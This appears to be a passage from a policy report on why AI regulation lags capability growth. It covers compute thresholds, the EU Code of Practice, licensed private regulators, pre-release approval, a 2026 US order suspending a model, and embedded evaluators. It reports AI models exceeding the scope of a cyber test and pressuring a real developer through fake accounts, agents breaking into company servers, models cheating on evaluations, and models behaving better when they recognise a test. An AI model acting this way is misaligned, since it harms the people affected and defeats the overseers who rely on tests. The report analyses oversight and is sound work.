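| EU Digital Omnibus (new dates take effect) | November 2025 | June 2026 | July 2026 | 8 | 2 |
| California, SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 | 3 |
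| New York, RAISE Act | March 2025 | March 2026 | January 2027 | 22 | 5 |
| Illinois, first duties | February 2026 | July 2026 | January 2027 | 11 | 3 |
| Illinois, yearly audits | February 2026 | July 2026 | January 2028 | 23 | 5 |
| China, generative AI measures | April 2023 | July 2023 | August 2023 | 4 | 1 |
| SAFE AI Act, start-up period only | – | – | 18 months after passage | 18 | 4 |

A state law like California's takes 12 months to go from bill to first duty. With a doubling time d of 4.24 months, that is about 2.8 doublings, so the horizon grows roughly sevenfold. The SAFE AI Act's start-up period alone is 18 months, or 4.2 doublings, a 19-fold increase (11-fold to 39-fold across the confidence interval for d). If Congress took up the draft in January 2027 and passed it as quickly as California passed SB 53, which would be remarkable, most of its measures would start in spring 2029,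 after more than six doublings.

If work on a law started now and took 51 months, as the EU's AI Act did, and the trend held throughout, time horizons would double 12 times, a 4,000-fold increase. A 12-hour horizon would grow to about 25 years of full-time work, though that figure is only illustrative because METR's tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Horizons grew more slowly while the EU was negotiating the Act. With the older doubling time of seven months, they would double about seven times in 51 months, a 150-fold increase.

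The number of doublings also doesn't measure the harm the delay causes, which depends on which abilities appear in the meantime and who gets them. Nor does it reflect that some rules become outdated much faster than others. A rule that contains a guess about the technology may be outdated after only two or three doublings, but a duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours makes as much sense for a model with a 100-hour horizon as for one with a one-hour horizon.

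### How a compute threshold goes out of date

Compute thresholds are guesses of this kind. The EU's Act places stricter duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, which it classes as posing "systemic risk". California's law applies to models above 10^26. Legislators chose training computation because a developer can estimate it before training starts, long before anyone can test the model. For years it was also a reasonable guide to what a model could do.

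Better algorithms weaken the link between the computation used to build a model and what the model can do. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* cites estimates from Epoch AI, made before mid-2025, that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. Suppose a law applies to models above a threshold of computation, and a dangerous skill takes exactly that much on the day the law passes. At that rate, three years later a developer could produce the same skill with 1/27 of the threshold, or less than 4%.

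The threshold also starts to cover models that nobody was worried about. By the same estimates, the computation used to train leading models grows four- to fivefold each year, or 64- to 125-fold in three years. A training run that was exceptional when legislators set the threshold becomes routine, and regulators have to spend time on models well behind the frontier. Raising the threshold would solve this problem but make the first one worse.

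Computation used after the initial training causes a different problem. Once a model has learned from text, developers now train it further through long periods of trial and error, and they let the finished model compute for longer on each answer. California's law counts the trial and error toward its threshold, but not the computation used for answers. In September 2024, six weeks after the EU's Act entered into force, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers and does better the longer it reasons. The computation used for each answer depends on the user and the price, and it can rise long after release, so a regulator cannot set a single figure for the model in advance.

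Training computation is no longer a reliable way to rank OpenAI's models by capability. Epoch AI estimated in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5 took less computation to train, even though it is the more capable model. OpenAI released GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-4.5.

How much this matters depends on who can correct the number. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold itself through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. It can also move a particular model that falls below the threshold into the stricter group, though someone has to notice the model first. In California, a state department reviews the definitions each year but can only recommend changes, which the legislature has to pass. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), the bill that preceded the final Illinois law, had a similar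 arrangement. If several states copy the same outdated definition, each of their legislatures has to correct it.

### What European experts expected

Experts on the EU's rules did not expect governments to keep up. For *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) ran a Policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds designed to bring out the range of expert opinion and the reasons for disagreement, rather than to reach a consensus as an ordinary Delphi survey does. In April 2024 they invited 203 people from EU institutions, universities, think tanks and industry. Twenty-nine took part, with 22 answering the first round, 19 the second and 12 both. The first round covered how likely and how desirable various developments were, and the second focused on particular policies.

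In the first round, 81% thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years, leaving gaps in regulation. Respondents were less sure whether the AI Act's approach of regulating by risk would hold up as general-purpose systems improved; 34% thought this likely, 24% thought it unlikely, and the rest chose the middle of the scale.

In the second round, the experts rated what would help the Act stay up to date. Enough resources for the authorities that enforce it ranked first, rated important or very important by 84%. Updating the Act through delegated and similar acts came next at 78%. Only 61% gave those ratings to a technology-neutral definition of AI, one that avoids naming particular techniques, even though EU lawmakers usually rely on such definitions to make a law last. Of the experts, 80% also disagreed that the EU should continue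 to rely on industry to regulate itself.

The survey had so few respondents that each one accounts for about five percentage points. Only 14% of those invited took part, and industry supplied two answers in the first round and one in the second, so the judgment on self-regulation comes almost entirely from people outside the companies. The survey took place in mid-2024, before any of the Act's duties applied, but events since then have mostly supported the emphasis on implementation. The high-risk rules were delayed by 16 months because the standards were not ready, although the wording of the rules was largely settled.

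### When slowness is useful

Lawmaking is slow partly because legislators consult the people a law will affect. One expert in the survey wrote that a democratic process "needs to make sure all societal groups are consulted", but suggested that governments look for more agile ways to make decisions while keeping such safeguards. Another was less worried about the lag and thought people often misunderstand the purpose of regulation. In this expert's view, a law expresses what a society values and new technologies have to adapt to it, so the law doesn't need to change every time the technology does.

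Making laws faster can also reduce democratic control. Verfassungsblog discussed this in the case of delegated acts, which let the European Commission change a law without the active approval of Parliament and the Council. Both can still object or revoke the power, which limits the loss of control. China's agencies face no comparable check from an elected legislature.

The EU's AI Act may be the best evidence that legislating slowly can help. If the EU had moved as fast as California, the Act would have applied from about April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release, and would have had no rules for general-purpose models. Amending it would have meant starting the legislative procedure again. The long negotiation gave legislators time to see what the proposal had missed. California also benefited from delay, since the veto of SB 1047 led to a second bill that passed by large majorities.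 Supporters of the first bill would say the second passed because it required much less.

The Centre for Future Generations criticises the EU's AI Act for taking over three years and being hard to amend, but also says it may have come too early and locked the EU into the wrong approach. Both criticisms can be true. A slow procedure catches some mistakes before a law is adopted, but it also makes the remaining ones take longer to correct.

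Slow lawmaking is easiest to justify for rules about hiring, credit, schooling and policing. These rules affect people's rights, those affected disagree about what is fair, and most organizations adopt AI slowly enough for legislators to learn from the early adopters. Delay can still do harm, because a job applicant whom a faulty system rejects in 2027 will not have the protection that the EU had promised for August 2026. Slowness is much harder to justify for a capability that could help someone attack a power grid. Open-weight developers catch up within three to six months, and even China's four-month administrative procedure would use up most of that time.

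Much of the delay also comes after deliberation ends. The EU's institutions negotiated the AI Act for almost 32 months, but the duties on general-purpose models began about 20 months later, and the Commission could not enforce them for another 12. Companies need some of this time to prepare, but how much is less clear, since California left three months between the governor's signature and the first duties, while New York left more than a year for similar ones.

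## Rules designed to be revised quickly

The parts of an AI law that go out of date fastest are usually details, such as a compute threshold or a list of required tests. Legislators can keep these details out of the statute and let someone else revise them without another vote. This shortens the delay in updating the rules only if someone notices that a revision is due and has the power to make it. The designs that governments have tried or considered differ mainly in who is given that job.

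### A broad statute with a detailed code

The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models but leaves the methods for meeting them to a separate General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Like a harmonised standard, the Code is voluntary, but developers that sign and follow it can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, opened the drafting on 30 September 2024 with a meeting of nearly 1,000 participants. It planned to finish by May 2025, according to the European Commission. The independent experts it appointed to write the text received 354 written submissions on the first draft alone, the Commission reported. The final version came out on 10 July 2025, about two months late and 23 days before the duties it explains took effect. The drafting still took just over nine months, compared with 41 months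 for the EU's first technical standard for high-risk systems. One likely reason is that a small group of experts controlled the text, while standards bodies try to reach consensus among their members.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 28 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta is not on the list, and neither are the Chinese developers of the strongest open-weight models. The Commission notes that Meta did later sign a code on marking AI-generated content.

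Developers that do not sign must explain to the AI Office how their own measures meet the Act and can expect more requests for information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules.

Revising the Code is slower than its purpose suggests. The European Commission's *General FAQ* commits the AI Office to review it at least every two years, a period in which the time horizon would double five to six times. The AI Office can propose changes sooner, but it must then invite the signatories to sign the new version, and a signatory can withdraw at any time. A company that dislikes a stricter Code can therefore stay out of it, which probably discourages the AI Office from asking for much more than companies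 already accept.

In a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the chapter asked the Commission to set up a review every two years or so and to allow emergency updates that take effect immediately in very rare cases. They also warned that nobody at the AI Office was responsible for following frontier AI development and working out what it meant for the rules. They wanted a dedicated unit for this and a safety staff of 100.

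The AI Office can also clarify the Code without reopening it. In October 2026, for example, it published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2026), which interprets a commitment about who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. The report gives companies a checklist without requiring them to sign the Code again, but it came out 15 months after the Code.

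### Duties that a test result triggers

Much of the Code can stay the same while the technology changes, because it relies on conditional rules of the form "if a test shows that a model can do X, the developer must do Y". The people who write the rules decide on Y in advance, so nobody has to negotiate once a model can do X.

Under the Code's safety chapter, each signatory writes a framework that sorts risks into tiers and describes the safeguards for each tier. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers must define the tiers before they test the model and base them on measurable capabilities. Developers then run light tests at "trigger points" during development, such as a certain date or amount of training computation, and assess the model fully before release.

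Suppose a developer builds 20 simulated company networks and creates a tier for any model that can break into at least five of them without human help. A template from METR contains a similar sample tier, for models that can carry out cyberattacks of a given sophistication on their own. The numbers and dates here are invented, but the steps follow the Code:

- On 1 March, a scheduled light test finds that the model can break into two networks. Training continues.
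- On 1 April, the model breaks into seven. This is above the limit, so the developer begins a full assessment.
- On 15 April, the assessment confirms the result. For this tier, the framework requires stronger protection of the model's weights, a filter that blocks hacking requests, and identity checks for security professionals who need unfiltered access.
- On 20 May, the safeguards are in place and the developer repeats the assessment with them switched on. Testers posing as criminals now get into none of the networks. The developer judges the remaining risk acceptable, reports its measures to the AI Office and releases the model.

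The capability appeared sometime in March, so governance lagged it by seven to eleven weeks. That is shorter than the three months or more that open-weight developers need to catch up, and no legislature could act that quickly.

The rule depends on the accuracy of the test. If the networks are equally difficult, a model with a true success rate of 25% would break into fewer than five of the 20 about 41% of the time, and the developer would wrongly place it below the tier. Starting the full assessment at three networks would reduce the chance of missing such a model to about 9%, but it would cause more false alarms. Cheating also makes the result harder to interpret. A duty that began at a 24-hour time horizon might or might not have applied to GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated.

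Developers also decide how much risk is acceptable. CSET argues that they cannot lower their standards just before a release, because they must set the criteria in advance. This protection seems weaker than CSET suggests, since the Code also lets developers update their frameworks if they record how and why. A legislature could set the tiers itself, but it would have to amend them whenever they went out of date, as with compute thresholds.

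A conditional rule also does not cover a danger that its drafters did not foresee. Anthropic had this problem with its voluntary safety policy. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that when the company fixes a rigid list of requirements for future models, those that matter very little can take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the largest risks turn out to be missing from the list.

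### Private regulators with a government licence

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would leave most technical revisions to private companies. They proposed this in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed it further in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The later paper argues that legislatures lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI. It also argues that if legislatures leave the rules to industry standards bodies, people whom voters cannot remove will decide questions of value, such as how much safety is worth giving up for efficiency.

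In a regulatory market, the government sets only the required outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It licenses private regulators, and every company in the industry must hire one of them. The private regulator writes technical requirements, monitors the company and penalizes violations. To keep its licence, it must show the government that its methods achieve that outcome.

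A private regulator can change its methods as soon as it finds better ones, and competing for clients gives it a reason to look for them. The government has to intervene only when it wants a different outcome, and an acceptable accident rate goes out of date much more slowly than a list of tests. But this depends on being able to measure the outcome. Hadfield and Clark's examples include fraudulent transactions, illegal content and car accidents, all of which happen often enough to count. If no one has yet used AI to make a biological weapon, the government cannot tell from the record which private regulator is best at preventing it.

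Companies also choose and pay the regulators that judge them, so a lenient regulator may attract more clients. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid them to rate mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. The problem will soon be practical for AI, since Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

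Paying regulators for each violation they find may not give them a lasting reason to invest in better tests. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2023) shows why, using a model from evolutionary game theory in which companies and regulators gradually copy whichever strategies have the highest payoffs. A regulator with excellent tests deters unsafe behaviour, so it finds few violations and earns little. Bova and colleagues recommend that governments instead pay regulators by default, and withhold the payment when a regulator misses unsafe behaviour that it should have found. This gives regulators a reason to stay vigilant even when companies behave well. However, the government needs some technical ability of its own to discover what the regulator missed.

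Anthropic (2026) calls the search for a lenient auditor "evaluator shopping" and proposes several remedies. A government agency could rate evaluators on the rigour of their public reasoning and randomly assign highly rated ones to developers. The industry could pay into a common fund, so that no evaluator depended on a particular client. Rules could also require evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and to wait before taking a job at a company they had assessed. Random assignment and pooled funding seem the most promising, because developers would no longer choose their evaluators or control their payment. But both measures would also remove much of the competition that Hadfield and Clark rely on to produce better methods.

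The market might be too small for competition in any case, since the United States has only about five frontier developers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that a government could assess them faster and more independently than a new private industry. Bova and colleagues also ask whether start-ups in this market could survive without an AI company buying them.

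Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators to use AI, for example to sample a bank's transactions continuously and check how its AI systems perform. They doubt that governments would build such tools. There is little evidence yet on whether AI makes regulators faster. The US Food and Drug Administration gave its staff an AI assistant in 2025, but mainly to help them read, write and summarize documents. Designing tests for frontier models requires more judgment, and AI models did this poorly when METR tried them.

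### Approval before release, as in aviation

A government could also require developers to pass a test before they release a model. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Dario Amodei proposes a system like that of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US agency that certifies aircraft. He argues that laws requiring only transparency made sense while the risks were still vague, but that binding rules are necessary now that models can find serious software vulnerabilities.

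Under Amodei's proposal, qualified outsiders would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control over AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The testers could work for a government agency or for licensed private organizations. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government could block the release or reverse it.

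A government could abuse this power to punish a company it dislikes or to favour a competitor. Amodei would therefore limit the power to the four risks, and Anthropic's framework offers several further restrictions:

- The agency would have to ask a court to impose a penalty or a ban. In an emergency it could act first, but its order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.
- It could act only on specific violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant risk, and not on its own opinion of the danger.
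- It would have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and developers could challenge its decisions in a fast-track court procedure.

These restrictions would also weaken the safeguard. An agency that cannot act on its own judgment could stop a wrongly cleared model only by showing that the evaluator was unqualified or lacked enough time or access.

Anthropic proposes that the agency review which developers the rules cover at least once a year, or about every three doublings. The rules would initially apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic would have to comply too, but it has an interest in rules that an established company can afford more easily than a growing rival can.

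Testing before release also requires enough testers. The Institute for Security and Technology reviewed a different US proposal that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and developers could release it anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore be effective only if CAISI had enough staff to evaluate every frontier model on time. Without a deadline, a staff shortage would delay every new model, including the safe ones.

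Aviation's approval system took decades to develop. The Wright brothers first flew in 1903, and Congress passed the first federal aviation safety law in 1926. That law, the Air Commerce Act, required the government to license pilots and certify aircraft. Much of the industry wanted it because fear of crashes kept customers away. In 1938 Congress moved these duties to a new agency. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people. Two years later, 55 years after the first flight, Congress created what is now the FAA.

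This history is encouraging in some ways. US air travel grew enormously and became much safer under strict safety rules, so requiring approval need not destroy an industry. Aviation regulators also have standing emergency powers. Nine days after a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the FAA issued an emergency directive without the usual public consultation.

But the directive told pilots how to respond to a fault in the flight-control system without fixing it. A second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, bringing the deaths to 346. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after most other countries had done so. The FAA had relied on Boeing employees for much of the checking when it certified the 737 MAX. This created the same conflict of interest that threatens a market for AI auditors. Certification had also taken about five years, even though the aircraft was a new version of an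 existing one. The time horizon would double about 14 times in that period, so the procedure would be far too slow for AI.

Engineers can also calculate what load will break a wing, but nobody can calculate what conditions will make a language model dangerous. Some models show signs of recognizing evaluations, so they may behave differently in a test, which a wing doesn't do. And a regulator can ground an aircraft but cannot recall an open-weight model. Aviation seems a good guide to the powers a regulator needs and to learning from accidents, but a misleading one to how long a test takes or how much it proves.

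### The order that shut down Claude Fable 5

Days after Amodei's essay appeared, the US government showed how quickly it could withdraw a model without any such system. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026 and also gave a few cybersecurity partners access to Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the company received an order to deny all foreign nationals access to both models, including those inside the United States and its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

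The government allowed some US organizations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable the next day, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government had issued the order three days after the release, and it stayed in force for 18 days.

The Commerce Department based the order on export control law, which lets it send a company an "is informed" letter that immediately requires a licence for a particular export. An ordinary regulation would require the department to consult the public first, but a letter does not. The official in charge of export controls told S&P Global that the department also doesn't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order the first known use of US export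 controls on a particular frontier model.

The legal basis for this is doubtful. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that one of the provisions the department cited, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, while the order covered nearly all foreigners. The other, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies, but neither provision establishes that using a model over the internet is an export. The user receives an answer, not the model's weights. The department could reply that foreign developers can train their own models on those answers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal basis at least plausible but noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access. A company that challenged the order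 in court on 23 June argued that existing law does not cover it.

The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said this enabled a cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor. In its own tests, several older models could find the same ones, and every model it tried, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but the government has not published evidence against it. If Anthropic is right, the order prevented very little, because an attacker could have switched to another model.

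The government did get some changes from Anthropic, which trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. The commerce secretary reserved the right to reimpose the controls. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

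The order was faster than any other measure described here, and that speed could matter a great deal if a model were dangerous. But developers could not have predicted the order. Anthropic had worked with the US government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the release, and the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Businesses that had built Fable into their products lost it within hours. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and that it was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic over a Pentagon blacklisting. Political motives are therefore hard to rule out, even if officials sincerely believed the model was dangerous.

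A statute could keep most of the speed while reducing these problems. For instance, it could allow an immediate suspension but require the government to give its reasons within two days and persuade a court within ten. Under that rule, the government would have had to defend its evidence by 22 June, eight days before it lifted the controls. Congress would have to pass the law before the next emergency, and agencies would still need people who could assess a reported vulnerability over a weekend.

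## How outsiders find out what new AI systems can do

A government can restrict or prepare for a dangerous capability only if someone has told officials that it exists. The US order against Claude Fable 5 came within days of the release because Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. Usually the information takes longer to arrive. The developer first has to notice the capability, which it may miss if it doesn't test for it. It then has to tell outsiders or let them test the model. The outsiders need time to check their results and write them up, and the developer may want to remove confidential details. The findings then have to reach an official who understands them and has the power to act.

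A quick outside test takes about two weeks. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) had access to it for 10 business days and used five tasks to judge whether the model would greatly speed up AI research at the company. METR did not check whether Anthropic was following its own safety policies, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it.

Deeper assessments take months. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine the risk that their internal AI agents might start operating outside the companies' control. The assessment period ended on 16 March and METR published the report on 19 May, 64 days later. At the current rate, time horizons grow by about 40% in that time.

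A careful assessment may describe models that are no longer the newest. In a February report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little catastrophic risk through automated research. In a review published in May, METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. By then Anthropic had built Claude Mythos Preview, which had a longer time horizon than Opus 4.6.

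### Government testers

The two best-known government testers are CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing body, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Their access to models has depended on voluntary agreements with developers, which OpenAI describes in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). US law does not yet require developers to submit models for testing, but the bills now before Congress would. The European Commission has stronger formal powers, because the AI Act lets it evaluate general-purpose models without the developer's agreement.

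Voluntary access can still be deep. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it gave outside testers of its o3 model, including the US and UK institutes (CAISI and AISI), early versions saved during training as well as the final release candidates. In May 2025, about three months before GPT-5 came out, AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. It tested them weekly and had tools that the public did not, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks online, and built an attack that got past its protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

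That lag is extremely short, but the case was easy because the people who received the warning could repair the fault themselves and had every reason to. If a tester finds that a model is very good at hacking, the developer may have to delay or restrict a product. Under a voluntary agreement, the developer also decides how early testers get the model, so the testers can't insist on more time if they find something worrying on the last day.

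AISI has shown that it can publish unwelcome findings. In 2026 it gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in a simulated network, with the model's cyber safeguards off and internet access on. The model was only supposed to retrieve a protected piece of data, but in 9 of 43 runs it went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. AISI published an incident report on 4 August and an independent investigation on 23 October, and it no longer turns on internet access by default in these tests. The report embarrassed AISI as well as Anthropic, which suggests it was candid. But a tester that relies on companies to grant access voluntarily still has a reason to avoid serious disputes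 with them over what it publishes.

### What a test before release can miss

Until recently, outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a model may do serious damage before then, while its developer is still using it internally. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors the model everywhere it runs, and testing the model alone reveals little about those procedures.

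Some models never reach a pre-release test. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. One of the models involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A rule requiring a government to test every model before release would not have covered the prototype.

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access like an employee's. In September, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to such a team in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The team would check the company's safety practices, report incidents and assess how the company trains its models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised the same.

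### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had started work in its offices. They have company equipment and can use internal tools, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

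OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for narrower projects by four organizations, which it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four are METR, Apollo, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab that studies model behaviour) and Goodfire (a company that analyses what happens inside a model as it works).

| Evaluator | What it examines | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
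| METR at Anthropic | Models, training and safety practices | Six people with employee-like access | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of trial-and-error training; a test of its monitoring may follow | Versions saved during that run, with training and monitoring records | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay |
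| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, data and staff | As above; Apollo also needs OpenAI's confirmation, or its own evidence, to publish what employees tell it |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; a handful of models, selected tests and transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models used only inside OpenAI |
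| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Its researchers use Goodfire's own analysis tools | It will publish findings, but mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's arrangements fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An evaluator can only ask for documents it knows about, so these restrictions could hide problems even if OpenAI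 grants every request.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the company chose credible partners and deserves some credit because nobody forced it to do this, but he compares Goodfire's role to contract work for OpenAI.

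The ban on publishing results about internal-only models seems the most serious limit in Transluce's agreement, because such a model took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so some people with authority over the company will see them. The agreement gives regulators no right to them. Transluce can also report which access it requested and which requests OpenAI declined, which helps readers judge how far to trust the conclusions despite the missing information.

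Redactions can matter even when the evaluator has excellent access, as in METR's study of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. METR was able to list which important evidence it could and could not discuss, but a government that wants to act on the findings has to trust METR's judgment or get the missing evidence another way.

METR and Transluce take no payment from the companies for these assessments, although OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs. Anthropic pays Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding. Until such funding exists, large-scale evaluation will probably depend on money from the companies being evaluated.

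### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei cites banking as a precedent for embedded evaluators, because government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own employees. In the United States, these examiners have a legal right to see the bank's records. The bank cannot choose them or send them away, and their agency can order it to change its practices. METR is at Anthropic by invitation and cannot order the company to do anything.

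In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) therefore rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. He also doubts METR's independence. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that under the rules for accountants, close personal relationships with the people they audit would be a conflict of interest.

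He is clearly right about authority. METR's record on independence is better than its social ties might suggest, since it has publicly rejected Anthropic's reasoning more than once. But one evaluator's good conduct is a weak basis for a system, because a company that disliked METR's conclusions could invite a more agreeable evaluator next time.

METR can warn governments, competitors and the public at once, which is one advantage it has over a bank examiner, whose findings usually stay confidential by law. An examiner's legal power also does not guarantee quick action. Federal Reserve supervisors knew about serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank well before it failed in 2023, but they did not make the bank fix them in time. An embedded evaluator can help outsiders learn about a danger sooner, but someone else still has to decide what to do about it.

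### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A review from October shows what a well-informed outsider can add to a company's own account. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's case had several layers:

- Its models were unlikely to be very capable of causing harm covertly.
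- The misalignment it already knew about was unlikely to do much damage.
- Severe misalignment that showed up in every kind of situation, and that Anthropic had nevertheless missed, was very unlikely.
- If a model did attempt something catastrophic, monitoring and other barriers had a reasonable chance of stopping it.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, without the access that METR's embedded team later received. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but asked only for minor changes.

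Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but their main reason was different. They thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

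So a reader of the public version would have reached roughly the right conclusion but trusted the safeguards too much. This matters because limited capability protects only until models improve, so any safety argument that relies on it has to be made again for each stronger model. The review appeared 97 days after 15 July, the date Anthropic's report covers, and time horizons grow by about two thirds in that time.

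METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out two weeks later. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. If they had, outsiders learned about it nearly four months late.

### When a model recognises the test

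All of these assessments are harder if a model can tell that it is being tested. An artificial setting or a suspiciously convenient opportunity to misbehave may reveal the test. A model that notices may act more carefully than it would in real use, and the problem is likely to grow as models get better at spotting such clues. Anthropic concedes in its risk report that this awareness may be more common than it believes.

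A simple calculation shows what this does to the results. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share r of real tasks, recognises a share a of tests, and always behaves well in the tests it recognises. Testers then observe misbehaviour at the rate

observed rate = r × (1 − a)

If a model misbehaves 10% of the time in real use, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves well in those, testers see misbehaviour in only 2% of tests. If the next model is no better in real use but recognises 95% of tests, the observed rate falls to 0.5%. The new model appears four times safer, although it has only become better at spotting tests.

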